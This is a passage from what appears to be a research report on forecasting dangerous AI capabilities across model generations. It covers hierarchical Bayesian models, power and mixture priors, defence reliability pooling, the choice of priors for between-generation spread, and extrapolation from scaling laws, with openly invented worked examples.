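The length ℓ sets how quickly relevance fades with distance. If ℓ is two generations, the correlation is 0.61 between neighbouring models and 0.14 between models four generations apart. Distance can reflect changes in the base model or training method as well as time, so that even a model from last month counts as distant if it was built differently.

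These two assumptions lead to different forecasts after a surprise. Suppose the latest model scored five points above the trend. A random walk with a fixed d carries all five points into the forecast for its successor, the Gaussian process with ℓ = 2 carries three, and a model that treats the departures as exchangeable carries none. The random walk is likely to be closest if the surprise came from a lasting change, such as a better training method, and the exchangeable model if it came from luck in one training run. Five or six generations are too few to tell these cases apart from the scores alone, so forecasters with a short series will have to choose ℓ largely by judgment and check how much the forecast changes with it.

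### The power prior

Instead of modelling why two sets of data differ, an analyst can simply count the old data for less. Ibrahim and Chen (2000), in *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models*, proposed a general way to do this. A likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of the unknown quantity θ. The power prior raises the likelihood of the old data, L(θ | D₀), to a power a₀ between 0 and 1:

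p(θ | D₀, a₀) ∝ L(θ | D₀)^a₀ × p₀(θ)

The last term, p₀(θ), is the analyst's belief before seeing any data, and is usually vague. With a₀ = 1 the old data count in full, and with a₀ = 0 they drop out. For values in between, the prior counts as a₀ times the number of old observations (Alt, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *hdbayes*). With a₀ = 0.25, 20 successes in 40 old test runs count as 5 in 10, and the standard error grows from 8 to 16 percentage points. Each predecessor can have its own a₀, so a forecaster might give 0.5 to the last release from the same developer and 0.1 to a rival's.

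The conclusion can depend on the choice of a₀. Ibrahim and Chen used an AIDS drug trial with 823 patients to help analyse a later one with 183. When the old trial's average weight was 0.02, the estimated effect of the drug on the log-odds of death or disease progression was −0.12, with a 95% interval from −0.82 to 0.57. At an average weight of 0.53, the heaviest of the five weightings they tried, the estimate was −0.36, with an interval from −0.72 to −0.01. This was the only interval that excluded zero, the value for no effect. They advise against relying on a single setting.

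a₀ can instead be estimated from the data, but Ibrahim and Chen's original formula for this leaves out a normalizing constant, which statisticians later restored. Without the constant, the formula favours small weights whether or not the two trials agree, because the probability of 823 particular outcomes is tiny and raising it to a smaller power makes it larger. This probably explains much of why an analysis of the AIDS example that started with an average weight of 0.5 ended at 0.02.

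Hierarchical models offer a more principled way to choose a₀. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models*, call hierarchical modelling the "gold standard" for combining studies and derive formulas that connect the two. In the simplest case, with one predecessor, no trend and normally distributed errors, the power that matches a hierarchical model is

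a₀ = 1 / (1 + 2n₀τ²/q)

where n₀ is the number of old test runs, q is the variance of a single run (0.25 for a success rate of 50%) and τ is the between-generation spread. The factor of two appears because the old model and the new one each depart from the common pattern. With 40 runs, a power of 0.25 corresponds to a τ of about 10 percentage points. If we keep that τ and increase the runs to 400, the matching power falls to 0.03, so the 400 old runs count as only 13. A forecaster who kept the power at 0.25 would count them as 100.

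Adding predecessors helps more than adding runs of each one. Five predecessors with 400 runs each, or 2,000 runs in total, are worth about 22 runs of the new model, and with this τ no amount of old data is worth more than 27. A short test of the new model can therefore outweigh a very large archive of old results.

### Commensurate and robust mixture priors

Statisticians developed the commensurate prior for cases with only one or a few earlier studies. Hobbs, Sargent and Carlin (2012), in *Commensurate Priors for Incorporating Historical Information in Clinical Trials*, note that a few studies are notoriously inadequate for estimating how much studies vary. They also warn that assuming full similarity instead can do drastic harm if the old data are biased. The commensurate prior centres the new quantity on the old one and treats the likely distance between them as unknown:

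θ_new ~ N(θ_old + d, 1/κ)

The clinical version has no d, but an AI forecaster needs it to represent the expected gain per generation. Without it, the prior will treat ordinary progress as a conflict. κ is a precision (one divided by a variance), so a larger κ means more borrowing. *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* writes this precision as τ, as do many other papers. It should not be confused with the between-generation spread tau, for which a larger value means less borrowing. Analysts give κ its own prior and update it as results for the new model arrive. One new model supplies only one difference to learn from, so the prior on κ has a large influence. If there are several earlier pairs of successive models, a forecaster can base that prior on how far apart the two models in each pair turned out to be.

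The robust mixture prior allows openly for the possibility that the predecessors do not apply. As van Rosmalen and colleagues describe it, Schmidli and colleagues introduced it in 2014 by adding a vague component to the prediction from a hierarchical model:

prior = (1 − r) × prediction from predecessors + r × vague distribution

Suppose the forecast based on earlier models is a capability score of 178 with a standard deviation of 4, and the forecaster puts 20% weight (r = 0.2) on a vague distribution with the same centre and a standard deviation of 12. Tests of the new model have a standard error of 2 points. The table shows the effect of a mildly surprising test result and of a very surprising one.

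| Test result | Weight left on the predecessors | Estimate without the vague part | Estimate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186 | 73% | 184.4 | 184.8 |
| 194 | 4% | 190.8 | 193.5 |

The mixture behaves almost like ordinary partial pooling when the test result differs mildly from what the earlier models suggest, but a large difference makes the estimate follow the test result instead of those models. Even before any test, including the vague part of the mixture raises the chance of a score above 188 from 0.6% to 4.5%. Forecasters can extend the same idea to allow explicitly for a jump in capability.

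A forecaster who widens the vague part of a mixture prior to allow for surprises can inadvertently put more weight on the predecessors. Widening it from 12 points to 120, for example, raises their weight after a result of 186 from 73% to 96%, because a distribution spread over a huge range gives very little probability to any particular result. Statisticians call this Lindley's paradox. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) adds that the vague part's centre also matters, and that a poor choice can make the average squared error grow without limit. For an AI model trained by a new method, there is a case for centring the vague part above the old trend, since developers adopt new methods expecting gains.

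### What happens when the old data mislead

Van Rosmalen and colleagues compared these methods on simulated drug trials. They used three old trials and one new one, with 150 patients in each arm, and ran 500 simulations per scenario. In the table below, a false positive means concluding that a useless treatment had an effect, which should happen 5% of the time. Power is how often a method detected a treatment that cut the death rate by 30%. The figures are percentages, and the false-positive rates are uncertain by two or three points either way.

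| Method | False positives, trials alike | False positives, trials moderately different | False positives, trials very different | Power, trials slightly different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New trial only | 4.6 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 69 |
| Complete pooling | 5.2 | 25.4 | 54.2 | 84 |
| Power prior, fixed at 0.5 | 3.6 | 15.6 | 42.8 | 84 |
| Power prior, power estimated | 3.8 | 7.6 | 10.2 | 82 |
| Commensurate prior (a version for survival data) | 4.4 | 14.4 | 17.2 | 83 |
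| Hierarchical model | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 76 |
| Robust mixture | 3.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 74 |

The fixed power prior, which halved the weight of the old data, gave little protection. When the trials were very different, it produced false positives 43% of the time. On the real leukaemia data, it moved the estimated treatment effect more than four fifths of the way from the new trial's result to the fully pooled one, whereas the hierarchical model moved it less than a third of the way. The comparison is a little unfair to both power priors and to the commensurate prior, because the analysts combined the three old trials into one data set for these methods, which hid the differences between the trials. A hierarchical model can use those differences to detect that the old data are unreliable.

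This protection limits how much an analyst can gain from borrowing. When the trials differed slightly, the hierarchical model's extra power was equivalent to needing about 14% fewer patients, a gain the researchers call useful but not spectacular.

In a result that bears directly on AI, the borrowing methods did not borrow less when survival improved steadily from trial to trial, and nearly all gave biased estimates. Adding the trial's place in the sequence as a predictor removed most of the bias. The simulations did not include a new trial that differed from the old ones by more than the old ones differed from each other. The robust mixture is meant for that case, which is also the one that most worries anyone forecasting dangerous capabilities. Its near tie with the hierarchical model here is therefore little evidence of which is better when a new trial differs that much.

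These methods borrow less from earlier models when new data conflict with old, so they can't make that correction for a model that hasn't been tested. Before testing, the forecaster has to set the weights by checking how well each kind of predecessor would have predicted the models that followed it. The methods can start adjusting these weights once there are results from the first checkpoints.

### Pooling in US defence testing

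Weapons testers have a longer record of working with families of related systems. The US Department of Defense tests vehicles in phases, with developmental tests that check a vehicle against its specifications under controlled conditions and operational tests that imitate use in the field. The Stryker, an armoured army vehicle, has to average at least 1,000 miles between failures serious enough to abort a mission. Testers usually estimate this average separately for each variant, dividing miles driven by failures in the last phase alone. *Improving Reliability Estimates with Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, an Institute for Defense Analyses study by Fronczyk, Dickinson and Freeman, reports that nearly every published analysis of a major weapon still used only one phase, although the National Academies had recommended combining phases in 1998, 2004 and 2015.

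They pooled eight Stryker variants, which share a chassis, across two phases:

failure rate of variant i in developmental tests = λᵢ

failure rate of variant i in operational tests = λᵢ / η

The rates λᵢ come from one shared distribution, so the estimates for variants with few failures draw on data from the other variants. The factor η, which lies between 0 and 1 and is the same for every variant, represents the loss of reliability when a vehicle leaves controlled conditions.

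The usual method gave the commander's variant an average of 8,494 miles between failures. That figure came from a single failure among six vehicles, none of which had driven more than 2,000 miles. The same variant had averaged less than 2,200 miles in developmental tests, and nobody had made major changes in between. Luck alone could explain the difference. If the true average were 2,200 miles, 8,494 miles of driving would produce at most one failure about 10% of the time, and one such result among eight variants is unsurprising. The hierarchical model gave a more realistic figure with a narrower interval. So did a conventional regression on data from both test phases, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from using the earlier data at all. The medical evacuation variant had no failures in operational tests, so the usual method could give only a lower limit for its average, while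 the hierarchical model gave an estimate based mainly on the other seven variants.

Fronczyk and colleagues describe the pooled estimates as both more precise and more accurate. Their results support the claim of precision, but the paper does not compare the estimates with how the vehicles later performed in service.

Testers can use the factor η with AI if they have run several older models on both a cheap benchmark and a realistic attack simulation. They can estimate the usual difference between the two results and apply it to a new model that has taken only the benchmark. They would have to drop the assumption that realistic conditions make performance worse, because users with better tools may get more out of a model than its testers did.

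In other respects AI models are harder to pool. Stryker variants share a chassis, and engineers know what they have added to it. An AI developer may replace the equivalent of the chassis between generations without telling outsiders. Pooling can also make an AI forecast less cautious. Pulling a high hacking score down towards older models' scores makes the new model look safer, whereas pulling the 8,494-mile figure down towards the other variants guards against fielding an unreliable vehicle.

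A second example in the study, with invented data, shows how an assumption can be mistaken for a finding. Four vehicles go through three test phases, with repairs in between, and the model assumes that repairs can only improve reliability. It showed clear improvement in all four, from about 50 miles between failures to 60 and then 90, while the usual method found improvement in only two. The study acknowledges that its model assumed growth. An AI forecaster who assumes that each generation must exceed the last on every dangerous capability will likewise find increases, even where a developer has shrunk the model or removed hazardous material from its training data.

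The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of earlier models. *The Conceptual Design Reliability Prediction Method* (Rajchel, 2020), a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, used hierarchical models to predict the reliability of a generic launcher before anyone had settled its physical design. Data on how often parts succeeded suggested that ruling out certain types of component would help. Data from the same publications on how often those parts failed over time made every option look equally good. A forecaster with both success rates and time horizons for the earlier AI models could run the forecast on each measure and check whether the results agree.

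### Borrowing too much and too little

In the earlier example, the predicted score was 178 and the test had a standard error of 2 points. A forecaster who is overconfident about the predecessors might give the prediction a standard deviation of 1. If the new model then scores 194, which is eight standard errors above the prediction, partial pooling treats most of the difference as noise and gives an estimate of 181. Before the test, this forecaster would have put the chance of a score above 188 at practically zero, so the developer would have had no reason to prepare for one.

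A forecaster who trusts the predecessors too little might choose a standard deviation of 20. This does no harm once a test result arrives, because the estimate stays close to the result. Before then, the 80% range for the score runs from 152, close to GPT-5's score, to 204, which is 30 points above Claude Fable 5.2's record. The chance of exceeding 188 is 31%, compared with 0.6% for a standard deviation of 4. A developer who acted on forecasts this wide would prepare for the worst before nearly every release and would soon learn to ignore the forecasts.

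Ibrahim and Chen, like Alt and colleagues, recommend trying several weights because the answer depends heavily on how similar the forecaster assumes the models are. For a dangerous capability, the forecaster should report the chance of crossing the threshold under each weight, along with the past generations that make that weight plausible.

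## Building the hierarchical model and computing a forecast

Once a forecaster has comparable scores from relevant predecessors, one equation describes the whole hierarchical model. For model i, which developer j released at time tᵢ,

yᵢ = a + b·tᵢ + mⱼ + eᵢ + rᵢ

where mⱼ ~ N(0, ω²), eᵢ ~ N(0, τ²) and rᵢ ~ N(0, s²)

The measured score y is the sum of a trend at the release date, a developer effect, a generation deviation and a test error. The first three terms add up to the model's true capability. The forecaster usually takes s from information about the test, and estimates ω and τ together with the trend and the effects.

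| Term | Meaning | Data that inform it |
|---|---|---|
| a + b·t | The common trend | Every dated score |
| m | A developer's usual lead or lag | The average of that developer's models; ω comes from differences between developers |
| e | One model's own departure | That model's score; τ comes from the scatter that remains after the trend and developer effects |
| r | Luck in the test | Repeated runs and resampling of the test's tasks |

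With one score per model, the equation alone can't separate e from r, so an error in s causes an error in tau. Suppose scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the test error s is 3 points, tau is √(25 − 9) = 4. A forecaster who thought s was 4.5 would calculate tau as √(25 − 20.25) = 2.2, and would expect the next model to fall much closer to the trend.

Repeated runs on one task tend to succeed or fail together, and ignoring this makes the test error s too small and tau too large. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 software tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They found that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

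The error can also be very large. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This interval implies a standard error of roughly 0.9 doublings, or more than three months of progress if horizons double every four months. All the models take the same tasks, so they share some of this error, and METR notes that comparisons between models are therefore a little more precise. An error that shifts every score equally shifts the trend without adding scatter, so s should include only the error specific to each model.

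### How the variances add up

For a model that nobody has tested, the best guess for e is zero, but the model could still depart from the trend in either direction. The variances are

variance of true capability = (standard error of trend and developer effect)² + τ²

variance of test score = variance of true capability + s²

A forecast of danger needs the first of these. The second is for judging afterwards whether a test result was surprising.

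The trend's standard error depends on how many earlier models there are and how far ahead the forecaster is looking. With n evenly spaced generations and no developer effects, the standard error one step beyond the last generation is given by

(standard error)² = (τ² + s²)(4n + 2) / (n(n − 1))

If tau is 4 and the test error is 3, the standard error of the trend's prediction for the next generation is 4.7 points with six earlier generations and 2.0 points with 26. A single developer rarely has enough releases to estimate the trend precisely, so forecasters fit it to several developers' models. This is the main reason for including a developer effect. If the new model comes from a developer with no earlier models, its developer effect is unknown and adds the full ω² to the variance.

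### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The trend and developer effect predict a capability of 150 for a new model, with a standard error of 2 points. Tau is 4, the test error is 3, and experts have judged that a true capability above 158 would be dangerous.

Before any test, the variance of the model's capability is 2² + 4² = 20, so the standard deviation is 4.47. The threshold is 8 points above the forecast, or 8/4.47 = 1.79 standard deviations, so under a normal distribution the chance that the model exceeds it is about 4%. If tau were 2 instead of 4, the standard deviation would be √8 = 2.8 and the chance about 0.2%. If tau were 8, the standard deviation would be √68 = 8.2 and the chance about 17%.

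Then the developer tests an early checkpoint, and it scores 158. The weight on this result is

w = 20 / (20 + 9) = 0.69

so the estimate is 150 + 0.69 × 8 = 155.5. Its variance is 20 × 9 / (20 + 9) = 6.2, which gives a standard deviation of 2.5. The threshold is now 2.5 points above the estimate, almost exactly one standard deviation, and the chance of exceeding it is 16%. The same steps with other values of tau give the following results.

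| Tau | Chance above 158 before any test | Estimate after the checkpoint scores 158 | Chance above 158 after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (complete pooling) | 0.003% | 152.5 ± 1.7 | 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 153.8 ± 2.1 | 2% |
| 4 | 4% | 155.5 ± 2.5 | 16% |
| 8 | 17% | 157.1 ± 2.8 | 37% |
| No limit (no pooling) | no forecast | 158 ± 3 | 50% |

The forecasters in this table all saw the same score and differ only in how far they think a generation can depart from the trend. The probabilities they assign after the test range from 0.04% to 50%.

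The calculation also treats the checkpoint as a noisy measurement of the finished model. If the developer's earlier models typically gained 2 points between this stage and release, the forecaster should add 2 points to the checkpoint's score. The estimate then rises to 156.9 and the chance to 33%, without accounting for uncertainty about the gain.

In practice, instead of fixing τ at one value, the forecaster uses statistical software to draw several thousand sets of values for a, b, m, ω and τ, with the probability of drawing a set proportional to how well it fits the data and the prior. For each set, the software computes the trend at the new model's release date, then adds the developer effect and a random deviation drawn using that set's τ. The results form the predictive distribution, and the share above 158 is the chance of danger.

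Averaging over tau in this way usually raises the estimated chance of an unlikely result, because most of that chance comes from the large values of tau. Suppose the forecaster gives tau a 25% chance of being 2, 50% of being 4 and 25% of being 8. Before the test, the chance of exceeding 158 is then 6%, compared with 4% when tau is fixed at 4. After the checkpoint's score, it is 20%, compared with 16%. The surprising score also raises the probability that tau is 8 from 25% to 32%.

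### Estimating tau from a few generations

Tau has the largest influence on this forecast, and the data say little about it. Suppose the forecaster has six earlier generations. Fitting a straight trend uses up two of them, leaving four independent departures. Suppose also that the scatter is 5 points, which is what a tau of 4 and a test error of 3 should produce. The likelihood of tau is then proportional to

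(τ² + 9)⁻² × e^(−50/(τ² + 9))

The likelihood is highest at a tau of 4, but it is still 58% as high at a tau of 2 and 44% as high at a tau of 8. Six generations provide little basis for choosing between a tau of 2, which gives a 0.2% chance of danger, and a tau of 8, which gives a 17% chance.

Even at a tau of zero, the likelihood is 22% of its maximum, because chance in the tests could have produced all the scatter. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) gives the general result that data can never rule out a spread of zero between groups. Because the data are so weak, the estimate of tau depends heavily on its prior.

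### Choosing a prior for tau

Gelman recommends starting with a uniform prior, which treats every value of tau as equally likely, when there are at least about five groups. With one or two groups this prior fails altogether, because the resulting distribution for tau has infinite mass at high values and implies no shrinkage. With three or four groups it tends to make tau too large. Gelman showed this using data from SAT coaching experiments in eight schools, keeping only three of the schools. The uniform prior gave a long tail of implausibly large values of tau. A half-Cauchy prior, which peaks at zero and falls away slowly, removed most of that tail when given a scale of 25 points, a little more than the expected value of tau. An AI forecaster must also estimate a trend, which may require more than three groups.

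The same paper warns against the inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior on tau squared, long a default in statistical software. People chose it to express ignorance, but it has a sharp peak near zero, in a range the data can't rule out. *A Bayesian hierarchical model for meta-analysis* (2026) still uses it in simulations of nine studies. *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found that priors from the half-t family, which includes the half-Cauchy, gave less biased estimates of the spread than the inverse-gamma in most settings. The inverse-gamma gave shorter intervals with similar coverage, so the case against it is less one-sided than the 2006 example suggests.

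Later advice favours tighter priors. In *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, Gelman (2018) reports having moved from uniform priors to the half-Cauchy, and then to a half-normal with a scale of 1. A scale of 1 only makes sense if the data are in suitable units. If capability scores run from 130 to 170, this prior would nearly rule out a tau of 4 in advance.

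The next table compares five priors using the six invented generations. The trend's standard error stays at 2 points, so any differences in the results come from the prior.

| Prior | Chance that tau is below 1 | Chance that the new model exceeds 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on tau | 4% | 10% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 5 | 7% | 6% |
| Half-normal, scale 5 | 7% | 5% |
| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) on tau squared | 32% | 4% |
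| Half-normal, scale 1 | 54% | 0.1% |

The first four forecasts differ by a factor of two or three, which a developer could tolerate. The inverse-gamma prior distorts the forecast less than its reputation suggests, though it puts a third of its probability on a tau below 1 when the data point to 4. The last prior is the most dangerous because it looks like standard advice, and a forecaster who copied it without rescaling would have dismissed the risk.

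A strong prior can decide the answer without anyone noticing. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) simulated two models on three tasks. Model B was truly better on one task, which had only 200 questions, and the models were equal on the other two. Resampling the data gave an interval for the difference between the models that included zero, while a hierarchical model with informative priors gave one that excluded it. The paper presents this as the prior helping to reach the correct conclusion, but the priors carried as much weight as 4,000 questions per task and put model A at 50% and model B at 52.5%. Priors that strong would have put B ahead even if both models had scored the same on every task.

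The spreads of other capabilities are a better source of prior information about tau. Gelman suggests partially pooling the spreads in an analysis by treating them as draws from a common distribution. In an agricultural-style experiment with nine sources of variation, this had the greatest effect on the source with the least data. A forecaster could estimate tau for mathematics, software engineering and general knowledge, where many models have scores, and use those estimates to inform the tau for hacking. This assumes that hacking ability is about as erratic as the other capabilities, so the forecaster should widen the prior if developers have begun training models directly for hacking.

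Partial pooling works well when each generation has few results. In *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026), it helped more with series of 10 observations than with series of 20 or 50. But it needs a fair number of generations to estimate how much they differ.

### Checking the model

The first step is to check that the computation worked. Epoch AI runs four independent chains of random draws for its capability index and compares them using a statistic called R-hat, which is close to 1 when the chains agree. It requires an R-hat of at most 1.01 and the equivalent of at least 400 independent draws for every quantity. Passing these tests means the software has solved the equations accurately, but the equations themselves may still be wrong.

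Before using the data, the forecaster runs a prior predictive check, simulating scores from the priors alone to see whether they look possible. A half-Cauchy prior with a scale of 25, suitable for the SAT, would fail on this example's scale because it gives an even chance that tau exceeds 25 points. Two models released on the same day would then often differ by more than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2.

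For a posterior predictive check, the forecaster uses the fitted model to simulate many histories and compares them with the real one on features that matter to the forecast, such as the largest departure from the trend line or any curve in the departures over time. If the scatter is 5 points, for instance, a departure of 12.5 points or more in either direction should appear in about 7% of simulated sets of six. If the oldest and newest models lie above the line and the middle ones below it, progress may have sped up, in which case a straight trend will forecast too low.

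The departures are also worth plotting against the scores. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI models. In that range, a small difference in ability produces a large difference in time horizon. A forecaster who measured departures in doublings of the time horizon would therefore get an inflated tau from models with time horizons in that range.

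A hierarchical model can predict held-out results well but still predict a new generation of AI systems poorly. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compared eight hierarchical models of how AI agents perform on scientific tasks. The best one's leave-one-out predictions, averaged for each task, explained more than 95% of the variation in success rates. But when an analyst leaves out one result, other results from the same AI model and the same task usually remain in the data. The forecaster needs a backtest to learn how well a method predicts a new generation.

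Finally, the forecaster should publish a sensitivity table. In the worked example it would contain at least the following.

| Change to the example | Chance above 158 before any test |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Tau of 2 or 8 | 0.2% or 17% |
| Test error thought to be 4.5, so tau estimated at 2.2 | 0.3% |
| Trend fitted to only six generations (standard error 4.7) | 10% |
| New developer, with ω of 2 | 5% |

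### Three visible failures

The most common warning sign is an estimate of tau at or near zero. The simple estimate subtracts the test variance from the observed scatter, so it can come out negative by chance. With six generations, a fitted trend, a true tau of 4 and a test error of 3, this happens 16% of the time. With a true tau of 2, the figure is 40%. Software that reports only the best-fitting value will then return zero, and the forecast becomes complete pooling. Gelman (2011) describes a weak prior that prevents this by keeping the best-fitting value above zero. Averaging over all plausible values of tau also avoids the problem, provided the prior is not concentrated near zero.

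A single generation can also determine the forecast. Suppose the test error is 3, and five of six generations departed from a known trend by 3 points and the sixth by 10. The average squared departure is 24.2, so tau is √(24.2 − 9) = 3.9, and the chance of exceeding 158 is about 3%. Without the sixth generation, the average squared departure is 9, tau is zero and the chance is 0.003%. The posterior predictive check may miss this, because the outlier raises tau enough that it no longer looks unusual. Refitting the hierarchical model six times, leaving out a different generation each time, will reveal it. The forecaster then has to decide whether the sixth generation was a fluke or the only example so far of what the next one might do, and for a dangerous capability should normally keep it in the data.

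A third failure comes from fitting only models that set records. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) does this in a simple forecast of the frontier, extrapolating the scores of models that were the best at release. It estimates growth of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. This approach is reasonable for forecasting the best model's score, but misleading for estimating tau or the trend of ordinary releases. If four models appear in each period and their scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of the four will on average be about 5 points above the trend, partly through luck in the test. The winners' scores will also scatter less, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. A forecaster who removed a test error of 3 points from that, by subtracting variances, would put tau at 1.8 instead of 4. The forecast for an ordinary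 release would then be centred too high and have too narrow a range. The simplest sign of this selection is a data set in which no model scores below its predecessor.

### Published forecasts of this kind

There appears to be no published hierarchical forecast of a dangerous capability across model generations, so the equation at the start of this section has no track record for this use. Luettgau and colleagues mention predicting an untested model's results from those of other models by the same developer or in the same family, but only as a possible extension of their framework. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) says that its author had not yet explored Bayesian models thoroughly enough to present them.

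*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) applies the full structure to a different outcome, the answers AI models give when asked about the risk from AI. It uses release date, an effect for each developer and an effect for each model within a developer. With 241 models, it could also let the spread change over time, and it found that newer models' answers lie closer together. A forecaster with six generations has too little data for that and has to assume that tau is constant.

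*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* is the most similar analysis of ability. It reanalyses METR's software tasks with data up to GPT-5.2, and models each AI system's ability as a trend at the release date plus a random departure, with no developer effect. Its most important result concerns the trend, which the worked example took for granted. Four trend shapes fitted the past data about equally well but gave different forecasts. With a straight trend, the 50% time horizon reaches one month in September 2028 (95% interval March 2028 to May 2029). With an accelerating quadratic trend, it does so in November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028). With a trend that levels off, it almost never does. The author says the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exact. The author also did no sensitivity analysis on the priors, reasoning that there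 was plenty of data. There were plenty of tasks, but the data on AI models were much more limited, and only the models provide information about tau.

A commenter, Korenblit, refitted the same statistical model with a bend in the trend. In this version, ability rose more than seven times as fast after early 2024, but the fit was only slightly better than with a straight line. A standard error computed from one assumed shape leaves out uncertainty about the shape itself. In the worked example, suppose a second shape fits equally well and predicts 153 for the new model instead of 150. Giving each shape half the weight raises the chance of exceeding 158 from 4% to 8%, with no change in tau.

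## Extrapolating from training compute and model size

The trends in the previous section relate capability to release date. A forecaster can instead relate capability to the model's number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), the amount of text it learns from, and its training compute, all of which the developer decides before training begins. Such a forecast usually predicts loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) from compute, and then predicts a test score from loss. The first prediction is much more dependable than the second.

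### From compute to loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a formula to their losses and extend it to a larger model. Such a formula is a scaling law. The best-known one, which Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022, is

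L = E + A/s^α + B/t^β

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an unlimited model with unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the training text grows. Training takes about 6st arithmetic operations.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both numbers by ten takes a hundred times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.81. The improvement is small for that much more compute, but forecasters can extrapolate it because it is smooth.

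Compute alone does not determine a model's loss. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens takes the same compute as training the 70-billion-parameter one, but results in a slightly higher loss of 1.96. Developers often accept the higher loss because small models are cheaper to run. Two models trained with equal compute can therefore differ in quality even when their developers are equally skilled.

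### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a well-known use of this method. OpenAI fitted the curve L = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using partial results from it, OpenAI used the curve to predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very close to the actual loss.

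OpenAI also predicted a test score, on a set of short programming problems called HumanEval. For this it used models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and the relationship

average of −log(pass rate) = a × C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the left-hand side falls from 3 to 2 between a model with a ten-thousandth of the compute and one with a thousandth. Each further tenfold increase then multiplies it by two thirds, so at full compute it is 2 × (2/3)³ = 0.59. The typical pass rate rises from e^(−2), or 14%, to e^(−0.59), or 55%.

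OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions for GPT-4 before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups according to how smaller models had done on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

OpenAI restricted the formula to problems that every model solved at least once, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. A hundred failed attempts are compatible with any pass rate up to about 3%, so if the small models never succeed, we don't know where to start the curve. This gap is serious for dangerous capabilities because the tasks that matter most, such as breaking into a well-defended system, are often those that every small model fails every time.

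Performance on some tasks did not rise steadily with model size. Hindsight Neglect tests whether a model judges a bet by its expected value instead of its outcome. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the larger ones did worse on it, so extrapolating from them would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, which in fact did far better. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested had near-perfect accuracy on Hindsight Neglect and a similar task.

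### Why scores are harder to predict than loss

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a skill that matters for few tokens can improve greatly without visibly changing that average. If one token in a thousand depended on knowledge of software flaws and the loss on those tokens fell by one unit, the average would fall by 0.001. The hundredfold increase in compute in the earlier example lowered the average by 0.12.

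Even a model's loss on a test's correct answers can be a poor guide to its score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) explains why for multiple-choice tests. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%. It gets the question right if the most likely wrong answer has 25% and wrong if that answer has 35%, but its loss on the right answer is the same in both cases. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to predict how probability moves between particular wrong answers as models grow, and that fluctuates much more than the probability of the right answer. The way testers score a task can also make steady progress look sudden.

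In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used published test scores to check how often the second link holds, and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely alter the trend. GPT-4's HumanEval result is therefore a poor guide to how well the method works in general, especially since OpenAI chose which problems the formula would cover.

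Most scaling laws also give a single curve without a range around it. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that this is too risky for deciding whether to spend more on training. For example, if a model's error has stayed flat so far, the data fit both a curve that has reached its floor and one that is about to fall steeply. They trained a neural network on millions of artificial curves, some with bends, so that it can predict a range of continuations for a real curve.

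However, when the observed part of an artificial curve ends in a steady fall, the curve never bends afterwards, so their range doesn't account for such late bends. Lee and colleagues excluded them because they thought them too hard to predict and expected that including them would make the ranges excessively wide. That choice is reasonable for a developer budgeting compute, but when forecasting a dangerous capability, a sudden change just beyond the data is the most important case to include.

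### How scaling laws arrived at partial pooling

OpenAI could fit its curves to models it had trained by the same methods as GPT-4. Outsiders have to work with published scores from many families. A family is a set of models that share a developer, training data and design but differ in size or amount of training, such as the versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Outsiders usually skip the loss and relate scores directly to compute. Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, describe the common starting point as

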